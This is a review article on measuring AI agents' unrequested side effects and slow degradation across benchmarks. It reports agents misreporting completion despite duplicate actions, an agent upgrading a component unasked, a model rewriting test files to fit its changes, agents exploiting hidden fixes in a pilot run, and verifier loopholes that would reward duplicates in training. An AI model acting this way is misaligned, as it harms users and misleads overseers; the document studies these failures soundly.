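*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* calls an action "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions. First, the action changes what is likely to happen, compared with doing nothing, to some part of the outside world named in a contract, such as a ledger, a database, a permission or a message to a third party. Second, the agent can't undo the change by itself, freely and at once, within time and cost limits set by the contract. Payments, emails and database writes count, but the agent's internal reasoning doesn't.

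Because the paper is about charging for risk, its definition includes payments that the user requested. An auditor can use the definition to choose which actions to examine, but not to identify which of their effects are unrequested.

The second condition works poorly for harm that builds up slowly. The office agent could easily delete a stray contact, so the contact might not count under the contract. But agents often leave changes they could undo. Trofimov and Novikov found 51 cases in which an agent did something harmful while recovering from an error, and in 49 of them the damage remained when the run ended. An auditor should therefore count reversible changes that remain when the task ends.

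Payments and messages need a separate record because comparing the data before and after a task can miss an action that the agent later reverses. If the agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance is right, but the customer was without that money until the refund.

### An audit of two benchmarks

Benchmarks use a program called a verifier to decide whether an agent completed a task correctly. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) investigates whether verifiers detect unrequested changes when the requested work is complete. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as payment and music apps. In WorkArena, agents use a web browser to fill in forms and place orders in ServiceNow, a business program.

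Abrich started from each benchmark's own correct solution and edited it by hand. Some edits left out work or entered a wrong value, and others added an unrequested change. After each edited run, a separate check read the stored data, and then the verifier passed or failed the run. Abrich counted a pass as a verifier error only if the separate check had confirmed the unwanted effect.

In one AppWorld task, the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich's edited run repeated the last one, so one coworker got two, and this run still passed the verifier. The verifier matches requests to the expected amounts by recipient, so it treats two identical requests to the same person as one. In another task, an edited run added the same song to a queue twice and also passed. AppWorld builds three variants of each task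 from a template, and the duplicates passed in all six variants of these two templates.

Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks from 16 templates. In 11 templates, the repeat added no write that the check could count, for example when the agent liked a song it had already liked. In the other five, the verifiers rejected the duplicate in three and accepted it in two.

Abrich repaired the verifiers by adding a test that required exactly one new payment request for each coworker who owed money, and another that required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired verifiers rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed all 13 earlier agent runs that the original verifiers had passed. In one of those runs, the agent had also started playing music that nobody asked for, which a count of queued songs doesn't detect.

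WorkArena already had a check for unrequested changes, a script on the web page that sets a warning flag when the agent edits a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result because serial numbers changed or the program could not edit certain fields.

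WorkArena can also run its verifier after every step, so Abrich tested that as well:

| Extra field | When the agent filled it | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | All rejected |
| Drop-down menu | Last | 4 | All rejected |
| Text, or link to another record | Last | 8 | All passed |

Abrich's explanation is that a drop-down menu signals a change immediately, but a text field does so only when the cursor leaves it. If the last field is a text field, the cursor leaves it when the agent clicks "submit", and the new page then clears the flag. A repaired version that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

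Both verifiers were much better at checking the postcondition. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and in the other nine the form's default value happened to match the request, so the record was correct. The choice of edits may partly explain this difference, because Abrich wrote them after reading the verifiers' code.

For the same reason, the audit does not estimate how often agents make such changes or how often verifiers miss them. Variants of a template almost always received the same verdict, so six passes from two templates are closer to two findings than six. The 36 WorkArena runs cover only 12 fields on two forms. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking automated actions, but the code and evidence are public.

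Some evidence suggests that agents send duplicate payment requests without anyone planting them. Of the runs that AppWorld's developers released in 2024, 249 created a payment request. The agent sent the same request twice in 29 of these runs, and in 6 of those, the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed their tasks, so none was wrongly counted as a success.

A verifier's errors can also affect training. Developers use AppWorld's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, and Abrich identifies three training methods that would give the run with the duplicate payment request the same full reward as the correct run. Training would not discourage the duplicate. Abrich didn't train a model to see whether this makes duplicates more common.

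### Why agents act twice

An agent may repeat an action because it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. Suppose it sends a payment and the connection times out. The payment may have gone through, may still be on its way, or may be lost, and the agent sees the same error in each case. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this problem with six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Li introduced faults into particular requests and compared the agents' work with a complete record of what the services had done. The study covers 25,930 runs and nine models. The six strongest models produced duplicates at very different rates depending on the fault:

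| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It went through, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later, after the agent had seen a time-out | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When only the confirmation was lost, the agents checked the service, found the completed action and moved on. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and often sent it again, so both requests took effect. Double delivery produced no error, so the agents had no reason to check.

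Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests unless the agent knows how long a request can take. For example, an agent that always resends a lost request within ten minutes will also resend one that takes an hour, because the two look identical for the first ten minutes.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request per key, so a repeat with the same key has no further effect. When every service accepted such keys, agents used them in 98 per cent of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

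Instructions also affect how often agents duplicate actions. Each task ended with a request to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that request for six models, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 per cent for faults that the agent could have resolved by checking. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a company can't rely on such reports to count duplicates.

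These percentages apply only to runs with a fault. Runs without one produced no duplicates. To get a rate per task, a company also needs to know how often each fault occurs in its own systems. For example, if one office task in 1,000 runs into a late request and 56 per cent of those end in a duplicate, a year's 182,500 tasks would produce about 102 duplicates. (All figures for the office agent in this section are illustrative.)

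Trofimov and Novikov studied naturally occurring failures. AppWorld agents write short programs that make several changes in a row. If a program crashes halfway, the changes it already made remain, and the agent may repeat them when it runs a corrected version. Among 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated a rate of 24.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 15.6 to 34.4. Almost all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app.

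Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries created duplicates. The other ten involved errors such as emptying a cart the user had filled earlier or ordering the wrong product. A rule that searched for repeated commands found 75 per cent of duplicates in the full sample but only 41 per cent of all harm, so there is good reason to compare the data as well.

### From a rate to a yearly total

Suppose that 0.2 per cent of the office agent's tasks leave one unrequested change. A year's work would then leave 0.002 × 182,500 = 365 such changes. But if the company first tests the agent on 300 independent tasks, the chance of seeing none is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, and the company might then conclude that the agent has no side effects.

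A clean test rules out high rates. At a rate of 1 per cent, 300 tasks would all be clean only about 5 per cent of the time. But a 1 per cent rate would still mean 1,825 unrequested changes a year, so a clean test can't distinguish a harmless agent from one that makes well over a thousand a year. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the company needs about 1,500 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one change. With 10,000 tasks, or 20 days of work, it would expect to see about 20 changes. A count of 20 is consistent with roughly 220 to 560 changes a year, a wide range but narrow enough for planning.

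These calculations assume that the test tasks are independent. If the 300 tasks are ten variants each of 30 templates, and the agent behaves the same way in every variant, the test provides only as much evidence as 30 independent tasks. The chance of seeing no change then rises to 94 per cent. For this reason, *Task Success Is Not Enough* bases its statistical ranges on its 47 templates rather than its 201 tasks. The test should also contain the same mix of work as the office, since a test with too few ambiguous requests would probably underestimate the rate.

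Some tasks leave more than one unrequested change. In the same benchmark, 337 runs with unauthorised changes contained 421 such changes, or about 1.25 per run. At that ratio, the office agent's 365 affected tasks would leave about 456 changes. To estimate the total, the company should therefore multiply the number of tasks by the average number of unrequested changes across all tasks, including those that leave none.

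Even a correct rate measures only how many changes the agent makes, not how many remain after repairs. If 1 per cent of the outstanding changes are repaired each day, as with the stray contacts, an agent that makes one new change a day will leave about 97 outstanding after a year, not 365. The repair rate will probably differ between components, because people notice a duplicate contact more easily than a wrong payment term.

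The number of damaged records can also be smaller than the number of changes, because several changes may affect the same record, and a later one may overwrite or even correct an earlier one. If the 365 changes fall at random on 4,000 contacts, they affect about 349 different ones. If they all fall on the 50 suppliers that the agent deals with most, they affect at most 50, about seven times each. But staff also use those 50 contacts most, so the smaller number of damaged records may cause more trouble.

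Multiplication can also give too low a total, because earlier errors can make later ones more likely. For example, a duplicate contact for a supplier makes the next request about that supplier ambiguous. If 1 per cent of tasks came to involve a duplicated contact, and the agent made an unrequested change in 38.8 per cent of those (the benchmark's rate for ambiguous tasks), the overall rate would rise from 0.2 to about 0.59 per cent, almost three times as high. Errors that the agent copies from one document to the next can grow similarly. A test that restores clean data before every task can't detect either kind of growth.

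## Testing damage to documents and code over repeated edits

A tester can detect this kind of growth by repeatedly feeding the agent's output back to it as input, with no repairs in between. Several groups built such tests in 2026, some for documents and some for code.

### Edits that should cancel out

It is hard to know what a file should look like after 20 edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this problem by using pairs of edits that cancel out. In one pair, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by expense category, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so nobody has to work out the correct result separately.

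Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each run has four steps:

1. The model receives a real document of a few pages, some related documents that it doesn't need, and an instruction to change the document.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it receives the changed document and an instruction to reverse the change.
3. A program compares the restored document with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100.
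4. The restored document, with any damage, becomes the starting point for the next pair. Ten pairs make 20 interactions.

Each field has its own parser, a program that extracts the parts of a document that matter. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and the tips for 20. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing the amount as 0.2 kilograms does not. General-purpose comparisons did much worse. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to judge how well documents had survived, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the parsers' scores on the harder cases, where the two documents were of similar length. A company that uses a second language model as its only check on an edited ledger may therefore misjudge the damage.

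The best three of the 19 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 25 per cent of the documents' content on average over 20 interactions. The average loss across all 19 was 50 per cent. Python code was the exception, with 17 models scoring at least 98. The best model reached that score in only 11 of the 52 fields.

The loss depended heavily on the length of the documents and the variety of the edits. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Removing the unneeded documents raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. In a smaller experiment, GPT 5.4 ended at 66.9 when the edits varied and at 87.1 when it repeated one pair of edits. An office agent that does one routine job on short files might therefore do much less damage than one that reorganises long files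 in many different ways.

### How far the result applies to office work

Few people split a ledger and then ask to have it merged again. Each edit must be reversible, which excludes many ordinary tasks, such as summarising a report or deleting old entries. The score covers both edits together, so it doesn't show which one introduced an error. A model could also do the first edit badly and still score well if its bad version is easy to reverse. Laban and colleagues estimate that models carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six steps, which probably makes some scores too high.

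Other features make the test harder than routine work. Many of the edits restructure a whole document, and splitting and merging were among the hardest operations. Local text changes, which are closer to routine tasks such as correcting a phone number, were easier. Nobody checks the document between edits, whereas in routine work a colleague might notice that half a ledger is missing. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the study as a controlled evaluation of how well information is preserved. The 25 per cent result applies to these edits and is not a reliable forecast for a company's files.

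Another weakness is that the models in the main experiment had no tools and had to write out each changed file in full, so every edit was a chance to miscopy something. An agent with tools could change one line and leave the rest alone. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a basic harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, which let them read files, write files and run code. Their scores were about 6 points lower on average than without tools. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

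This shows that tools don't automatically prevent damage, but it is weak evidence about a well-designed harness. The models still often rewrote files by hand, and Laban and colleagues note that they did not optimise the harness. A company should test the harness it uses, especially if it shows the agent a list of changed lines before saving.

### Predicting a long run from a short one

Twenty interactions take time and money, so a tester may be tempted to run one pair of edits and extrapolate. The simplest assumption is that the document keeps the same fraction of its content each time. If a model scores 91.5 after one pair, it should score 100 × 0.915¹⁰, or about 41, after ten. The published scores make it possible to check this prediction:

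| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

The prediction is too low for all 19 models, by between 7 and 31 points. Subtracting the same number of points each time would be even less accurate, giving 15 for GPT 5 and 11 for Kimi K2.5. The first score also does not distinguish these two models well, since Kimi K2.5 starts 0.4 points behind GPT 5 and finishes almost 16 points ahead.

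Averaging over different documents partly explains why the compounded estimate is too low. Suppose half the documents lose nothing in each pair of edits and the other half lose 17 per cent. The average after one pair is 91.5, the same as GPT 5's. After ten pairs, the first half are still intact and the second half are down to about 16, so the average is 58, whereas compounding the 91.5 average gives 41. The fields in DELEGATE-52 did differ this much, as the Python results show. Repetition probably contributed too, since most documents had fewer than ten different pairs of edits and later rounds reused them.

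A somewhat longer test makes extrapolation much more accurate. Extrapolating from the loss between interactions 8 and 10 gives scores of about 45 for GPT 5 and 63 for Kimi K2.5, close to the actual results. But the decline can slow without stopping. In a separate run of 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 at the end, and it was still losing content. A shared file that the office agent edits once a week would reach 20 edits in under five months and 100 in about two years.

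Short tests can therefore overstate or understate the damage. Multiplying the first loss overstated it here, but can understate it when one error causes others. A tester needs to measure the damage at enough points along the way to see which is happening.

### Mostly large losses

Average scores fall smoothly, but the scores of individual documents tend to fall in sudden, large drops. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one pair of edits a critical error, and these errors account for at least 80 per cent of the total loss for every model. They conclude that the damage does not come mainly from small errors adding up.

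A good check of a single edit could thus catch much of the damage in DELEGATE-52, unlike the office agent's stray contacts. In an average run, GPT 5.4's drops added up to 32.7 points, including 26.4 from critical errors. If a reviewer had reversed every critical error and nothing else had changed, the document would still have lost about 6 points through smaller drops over 20 interactions.

Rare, large losses are also easy to miss in a short test. For GPT 5.4, 13.9 per cent of runs had a critical error within the first two interactions and 55.2 per cent had one by the twentieth. Someone who ran ten independent tests of two interactions each would have a 22 per cent chance of seeing no critical errors.

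The kind of damage affects which checks will work. The weakest models mainly dropped content, which is easy to notice because the document shrinks. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, missing content accounted for only 22 to 27 per cent of the loss, and the rest was content that was still present but wrong. Counting a ledger's entries before and after an edit would miss most of these errors, but comparing the balance of each account would catch many of the wrong amounts.

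### Code that an agent keeps extending

An agent can also do lasting damage while adding what people asked for. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to a program when an agent has to extend it repeatedly. The revised benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, and later checkpoints require support for other programming languages, more flexible search patterns and automatic corrections.

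At each checkpoint, the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. Hidden tests check only what the finished program does, so the agent can organise the code in any way. A shortcut at the first checkpoint can make all the later checkpoints harder.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job). They first calculate a "mass" for each function *f*:

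mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

CC stands for cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, which is roughly the number of decision points plus one. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

In this illustrative example, an agent has to add a feature to a program with three functions. It can squeeze the feature into function A or write a new function, D:

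| Function | Before | Feature added to A | Feature in new function D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | CC 10, 25 lines: mass 50 | CC 12, 36 lines: mass 72 | Mass 50 |
| B | CC 4, 9 lines: mass 12 | Mass 12 | Mass 12 |
| C | CC 3, 16 lines: mass 12 | Mass 12 | Mass 12 |
| D | – | – | CC 3, 11 lines: mass 10 |
| Erosion | 0 / 74 = 0 | 72 / 96 = 0.75 | 0 / 84 = 0 |

Both programs could do the same thing. Function A was already large before the change, so the jump from 0 to 0.75 also shows that the measure is very sensitive to its cut-off in a small program.

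Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

verbosity = lines that are duplicated, wasteful or both / all lines

If a 200-line program has 50 duplicated lines and 40 wasteful ones, and 20 lines are both, its verbosity is (50 + 40 − 20) / 200 = 0.35.

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew at every checkpoint, from 38 lines to 240, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. The agent had written almost the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing one shared function.

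To see whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects by human developers, using up to 30 points in each project's history:

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per checkpoint | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per checkpoint | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

Verbosity also rose in 68 per cent of the human projects with enough data, not far below the agents' 75.5 per cent, so the larger difference is in how fast it rose. That comparison of speed is rough, because an agent's checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while a human project's checkpoint is a sample from a history that may span decades. The list of wasteful patterns used to measure verbosity may also be biased against agents, since it draws partly on habits seen in their code. Erosion is measured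 without that list, and the gap between agents and humans is still twofold. Field studies of projects that adopted coding agents can avoid some of these problems.

A more basic problem is that the measures may not capture anything that matters. Erosion had almost no correlation (−0.018) with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint, and only a weak one (0.167) with that checkpoint's cost. Line count predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Erosion may still make code harder for people to read or cause problems more than one checkpoint later, but the benchmark doesn't test either. For now, it is better to treat the two scores as descriptions of the code than as measures of harm.

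### Why Python survives one test and decays in the other

Most models returned Python files almost intact in DELEGATE-52, yet the Python programs in SlopCodeBench usually got worse. These results are compatible because DELEGATE-52 measures fidelity and SlopCodeBench measures structure. An agent that copied a 240-line function without an error would have perfect fidelity, however badly organised the function was. The tasks also differ, since a document in DELEGATE-52 should end up matching the original, while a program in SlopCodeBench has to grow and the agent must decide where each new part goes.

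The same distinction between fidelity and structure applies to office files. A ledger can contain the right amounts while the shared folder around it accumulates files called "final", "final 2" and "final corrected". Checking the ledger against the invoices measures its fidelity, while timing how long colleagues take to find a fact measures the structure of the files. Both checks are needed, even if one gives a good result.

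### A better start with the same decline

A team that notices its files getting worse will probably try better instructions first. Orlanski and colleagues tested a prompt that told agents to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and similar habits. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the effect. The abstract puts the reduction in initial erosion and verbosity at up to a third, while the main text puts it at up to 62.3 per cent for erosion and 34.8 per cent for verbosity. The detailed results for three OpenAI models, averaged over whole runs, are closer to the main text:

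| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 to 0.42 (−34%) | 0.46 to 0.31 (−33%) | 11.2% to 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 to 0.28 (−45%) | 0.33 to 0.24 (−27%) | 10.7% to 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 to 0.21 (−57%) | 0.32 to 0.21 (−34%) | 14.8% to 9.2% |

"Up to a third" is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion. With the prompt, two of the three models also passed fewer checkpoints.

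The prompt lowered the starting level of erosion but did little to slow its growth. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to finish with this prompt. Erosion grew by an average of 0.0264 per checkpoint across the agents, so the reduction of 0.22 for GPT 5.3 Codex offsets about eight checkpoints of growth.

For an agent that works for years, the rate at which damage grows usually matters more than its starting level. Suppose colleagues need 1.5 minutes to find a fact in the office's shared files, this time grows by 0.1 minutes a month, and the limit is 3 minutes. The search time would reach the limit after 15 months. An instruction that cuts the starting time to 1 minute would postpone this to month 20, and a monthly tidy-up that only halves the growth would postpone it to month 30. After the first month, however, the instruction would look much better than the tidy-up,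 so the team has to keep measuring for several months after any change.

### Damage inherited from earlier steps

An agent may do worse late in a sequence because of its earlier mistakes or because the later steps are harder. In SlopCodeBench, agents passed all tests of the core functions at 64.6 per cent of checkpoints at the start of a sequence, but only 35.5 per cent at the end. The benchmark can't separate the two causes because agents never start a late checkpoint from good code.

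*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison using SWE-STEP, a dataset of 168 tasks from six Python projects. Each task is a chain of 3 to 11 pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers proposed for the project. The agent either starts every pull request from clean code written by people (the isolated condition) or continues from its own code (the sequential condition).

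On a subset of 80 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 (66.25 per cent) in isolation and 35 (43.75 per cent) in sequence. The other four models' completion rates fell by 7.5 to 20 percentage points. A company that tests an agent only on clean copies could therefore overestimate how well the agent will do on files it has already changed.

Bad code explains only part of the difference. In the sequential condition, the agent also keeps its earlier conversation and must still pass the earlier tests. Gemini 3 Pro, acting as a judge, attributed 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures to confusion with a previous request. In one case, the agent saw leftover test results from an earlier pull request and implemented that request again, leaving the new bug unfixed. A carried-over conversation can cause such confusion even if the code is perfect.

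Shastry and colleagues also found that agents' code was more complex than the human developers' solutions and needed more work to fix. In the Haystack project, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven pull requests, but the estimated work to fix its code rose sharply near the end, while the estimate for the human code stayed near zero.

### Results for newer models

The DELEGATE-52 results stop at models from early 2026. Laban and colleagues tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 that were 16 months apart, and the final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5. Newer models may well do better, but we don't know by how much. Simple extrapolation failed within a run, which is a reason not to estimate the improvement from a short test.

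*Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) describes a more recent test on code, in which the software founder Dex Horthy ran newer models on six SlopCodeBench problems with 30 checkpoints in total. Two runs of Kimi K3 passed 8 and 7 checkpoints, and Fable and Sol each passed 10. Their 33 per cent is well above the earlier best of 14.8 per cent, but the six problems may be easier than the full benchmark. Horthy doesn't regard the test as conclusive, and his company sells tools for supervising coding agents. He reports that defects still accumulated in every model's code, but gives no erosion or verbosity scores.

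Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) ran a larger test in *Multi-step SWE*, giving nine models 69 chains of 5 to 15 programming tasks, each with a time limit of at least two hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8 per cent of the tasks but completed only 18.5 per cent of its attempts at whole chains. Across all models, agents passed 70.2 per cent of tasks that followed a success and 14.1 per cent of those that followed a failure.

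Inherited damage seems to explain that gap, but other causes are possible. Some chains are hard throughout, so a weak model will fail many steps in a row regardless of the code it starts from. Most steps also repeat tests of earlier features, so one unrepaired fault can count as a failure several times. Zeng and colleagues leave the comparison with clean code to future work.

One of their cases is a clear side effect. While moving an old program to newer software, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component called Guice without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the program's behaviour with the original, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade. The comparison revealed the change without a reviewer who knew what to look for.

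Agents often fail to fix a fault quickly even when told about it. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, told agents which requirements their code had failed to meet. Across 12 models, agents recovered from only 15.4 per cent of failed stages within two corrections, although the best model eventually completed 72.1 per cent of the tasks. A company that relies on its agent to fix its own mistakes should measure how often the repairs succeed and whether they break anything else.

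### A test for the office agent's files

A company can avoid the need for reversible edits if it can calculate the correct result. For example, a tester could prepare 500 ordinary requests for the ledger, such as posting an invoice or correcting a payment term, and write a program that works out the right ledger after each one. The tester then makes two copies of the data:

- In the continuous copy, the agent works through all the requests and nobody repairs anything.
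- In the restored copy, the tester puts the correct files back before every request.

The agent starts a new session for each request in both copies, so that an old conversation can't confuse it. The tester counts only new errors, in blocks of 100 requests. Suppose the agent makes 2 new errors per block in the restored copy from beginning to end. If it also makes 2 per block in the continuous copy, its errors are adding up but not causing more errors. If the number in the continuous copy rises from 2 to 5, while the restored copy stays at 2, earlier damage is probably making later work worse. (These figures are illustrative, and with counts this small the tester would need to repeat the test many times to rule out chance.)

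The restored copy also controls for the difficulty of the requests, because both copies receive the same requests in the same order. If errors rise equally in both, the later requests are harder and the agent's earlier work isn't the cause.

The ledger covers fidelity. To test structure, the tester could give the agent a copy of the shared folders and ask colleagues to find ten facts in it before the test, halfway through and at the end. The tester needs at least three measurements to see whether the decline is speeding up or slowing down. The facts should be different but equally hard to find each time, or colleagues will get faster because they remember where to look.

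## Testing agents that are never reset

The ledger test starts a new session for every request, so it measures only the damage that stays in the files. A persistent agent also carries over its conversation, its notes, the scripts it has written and the jobs it has scheduled. Most benchmarks wipe all of these before each task. Ding and colleagues point out that this is convenient because a tester only has to check the current request and actions. But a reset also deletes the state that slow effects depend on, so testers can't observe a saved password outlasting the permission to use it, or an old summary overriding newer evidence.

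### How to build a paired test

To find out what persistence changes, a tester can extend the ledger test's comparison to everything the agent keeps, giving it the same tasks under two conditions, fresh and in sequence:

1. Choose tasks that share one environment, such as one office's data, and put them in an order in which each task stays possible if the earlier ones go as intended.
2. In the fresh condition, restore the data and clear the conversation, notes and scripts before every task.
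3. In the sequence condition, do this only once, at the start.
4. Keep the model, instructions, time limits and graders the same.
5. Compare each task's result in the sequence with the fresh result for the same task.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses the same design for research tasks but leaves out the first task, because it has no history in either condition. Leaving it out matters most for short sequences, where the first task may be a quarter of the data.

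The tester also has to choose what data a later task, such as the tenth, starts from in the fresh condition. The original data are the simplest choice, but then the two conditions also differ by the legitimate results of nine tasks, such as a longer contact list. Starting from the data that nine correct tasks would have produced isolates the agent's mistakes but takes more preparation. If the agent does worse in sequence, the tester can repeat the test with the files kept and the conversation cleared, then with the files reset and the conversation kept, to see which causes the drop in performance.

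### No Reset: steady averages, less consistent results

Froger and colleagues made paired tests out of two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Its 255 tasks form 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks, and the phone's data, including the agent's errors, carry over from one task to the next. SWE-Bench Pro contains problems that developers reported in real software projects. Its 420 tasks form 11 sequences, one per project, with up to 40 tasks each. Three models did every phone sequence five times and every coding sequence three times.

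The table shows how each model's results changed, in percentage points, between the fresh and sequence conditions. The first number in each cell is the change in average accuracy. The second is the change in consistency, the share of tasks that the model solved in every run.

| Model | Phone: finding information | Phone: carrying out actions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.4 / −1.2 | −3.0 / −6.3 | −0.8 / −4.0 |
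| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 / +5.0 | −2.7 / −13.7 | −0.2 / −7.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 / −16.3 | −6.3 / −8.4 | −6.1 / −10.7 |

Two models roughly kept their average accuracy, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell by 5.9 points. Consistency fell in eight of the nine cases. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's average accuracy barely changed, from 53.8 to 53.6 per cent, but the share of tasks it solved all three times fell from 44.5 to 36.9 per cent.

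An average score may not show such a change. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and an agent that solves every task half the time both average 50 per cent. Over three runs, the first has a consistency (the share of tasks solved every time) of 50 per cent and the second 12.5 per cent. A company can learn which tasks the first agent fails and stop assigning them, but it can't predict when the second will fail.

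These results are less certain than the table may suggest. The 95 per cent interval for DeepSeek v4 Pro's loss on phone actions runs from about −13.8 to +1.2 points, so that loss could be due to chance, although its other two losses are clearer. For Opus 4.6, the interval on the same tasks includes a loss of up to 8 points, so "kept its average" means only that the test found no clear drop. Froger and colleagues give no intervals for consistency. It fell in eight of nine cases, which is suggestive, but the cases are not independent because they share three models and the same tasks.

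### What the agents carried over

All three models put in less effort when they did the tasks in sequence, writing 20 to 60 per cent fewer tokens. On the phone tasks, the drop began at the second task, well before the conversation became too long for the model to handle. On the coding tasks, the models looked at 24 to 32 per cent fewer files. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 needed to look at fewer because they reused what they had learned about each project.

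The contacts script that stopped at 130 records came from the same habit. The agents wrote scripts unprompted, to avoid reading long lists and to run searches the contacts app didn't support, such as finding all Swedish contacts under 40. Opus 4.6 wrote a more careful script that compared the number of contacts fetched with the total the app reported, and stopped only when they matched. Resets would have limited the damage from the 130-record script to a single task.

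DeepSeek v4 Pro's roughly tenfold increase in edits to existing test files also reflects a shift toward making broad changes early and then rewriting the tests to fit them. Unlike SlopCodeBench, the coding half of the study restores clean code before each task, so it can't show how such damage builds up.

Froger and colleagues found that all three models did worse on the coding tasks in sequence when they could keep up to a million tokens of history than when they had a 200,000-token window with regular summaries. DeepSeek v4 Pro's loss relative to the fresh condition grew to 15.1 points. Training may help more than a longer history. Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model, lost 20.2 points on the coding tasks in sequence, but only 6.0 after its developers trained it on sequences of phone tasks.

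A misconfigured pilot run, which the researchers excluded, shows another kind of behaviour that resets hide. The agents discovered early on that they could copy the official fixes from a project's hidden history, and by the third task they were solving everything. The exploit never appeared in the fresh condition because each reset erased the discovery.

The study has two gaps for an auditor. Its main results count solved tasks but not unrequested changes, so a tester should also compare the data before and after each task. The researchers reran tasks after crashes and outages so those failures wouldn't affect later tasks. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes the lost connections and half-finished programs that lead agents to do things twice.

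### Four ways memory gets worse

An agent's memory can decline even if its files are perfect. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe a benchmark called AgingBench that separates four kinds of decline. The supplier Harding can illustrate them:

- **Compression:** the agent shortens its notes and drops a detail, such as Harding's payment term.
- **Interference:** the detail is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out, and the agent uses the payment term of another supplier.
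- **Revision:** Harding's term changes from 30 to 60 days, and the agent goes on using 30.
- **Maintenance:** the company replaces the model that manages the notes, and the new model loses facts that the old one had kept.

The main experiments simulate 50 sessions of conversation between a user and an assistant. The user states the key facts in the first eight sessions, and later sessions add similar facts about other people and updates to facts that change. The assistant answers questions at ten points from session 8 to session 50, and a program checks the answers against a key. Some experiments run for 200 sessions.

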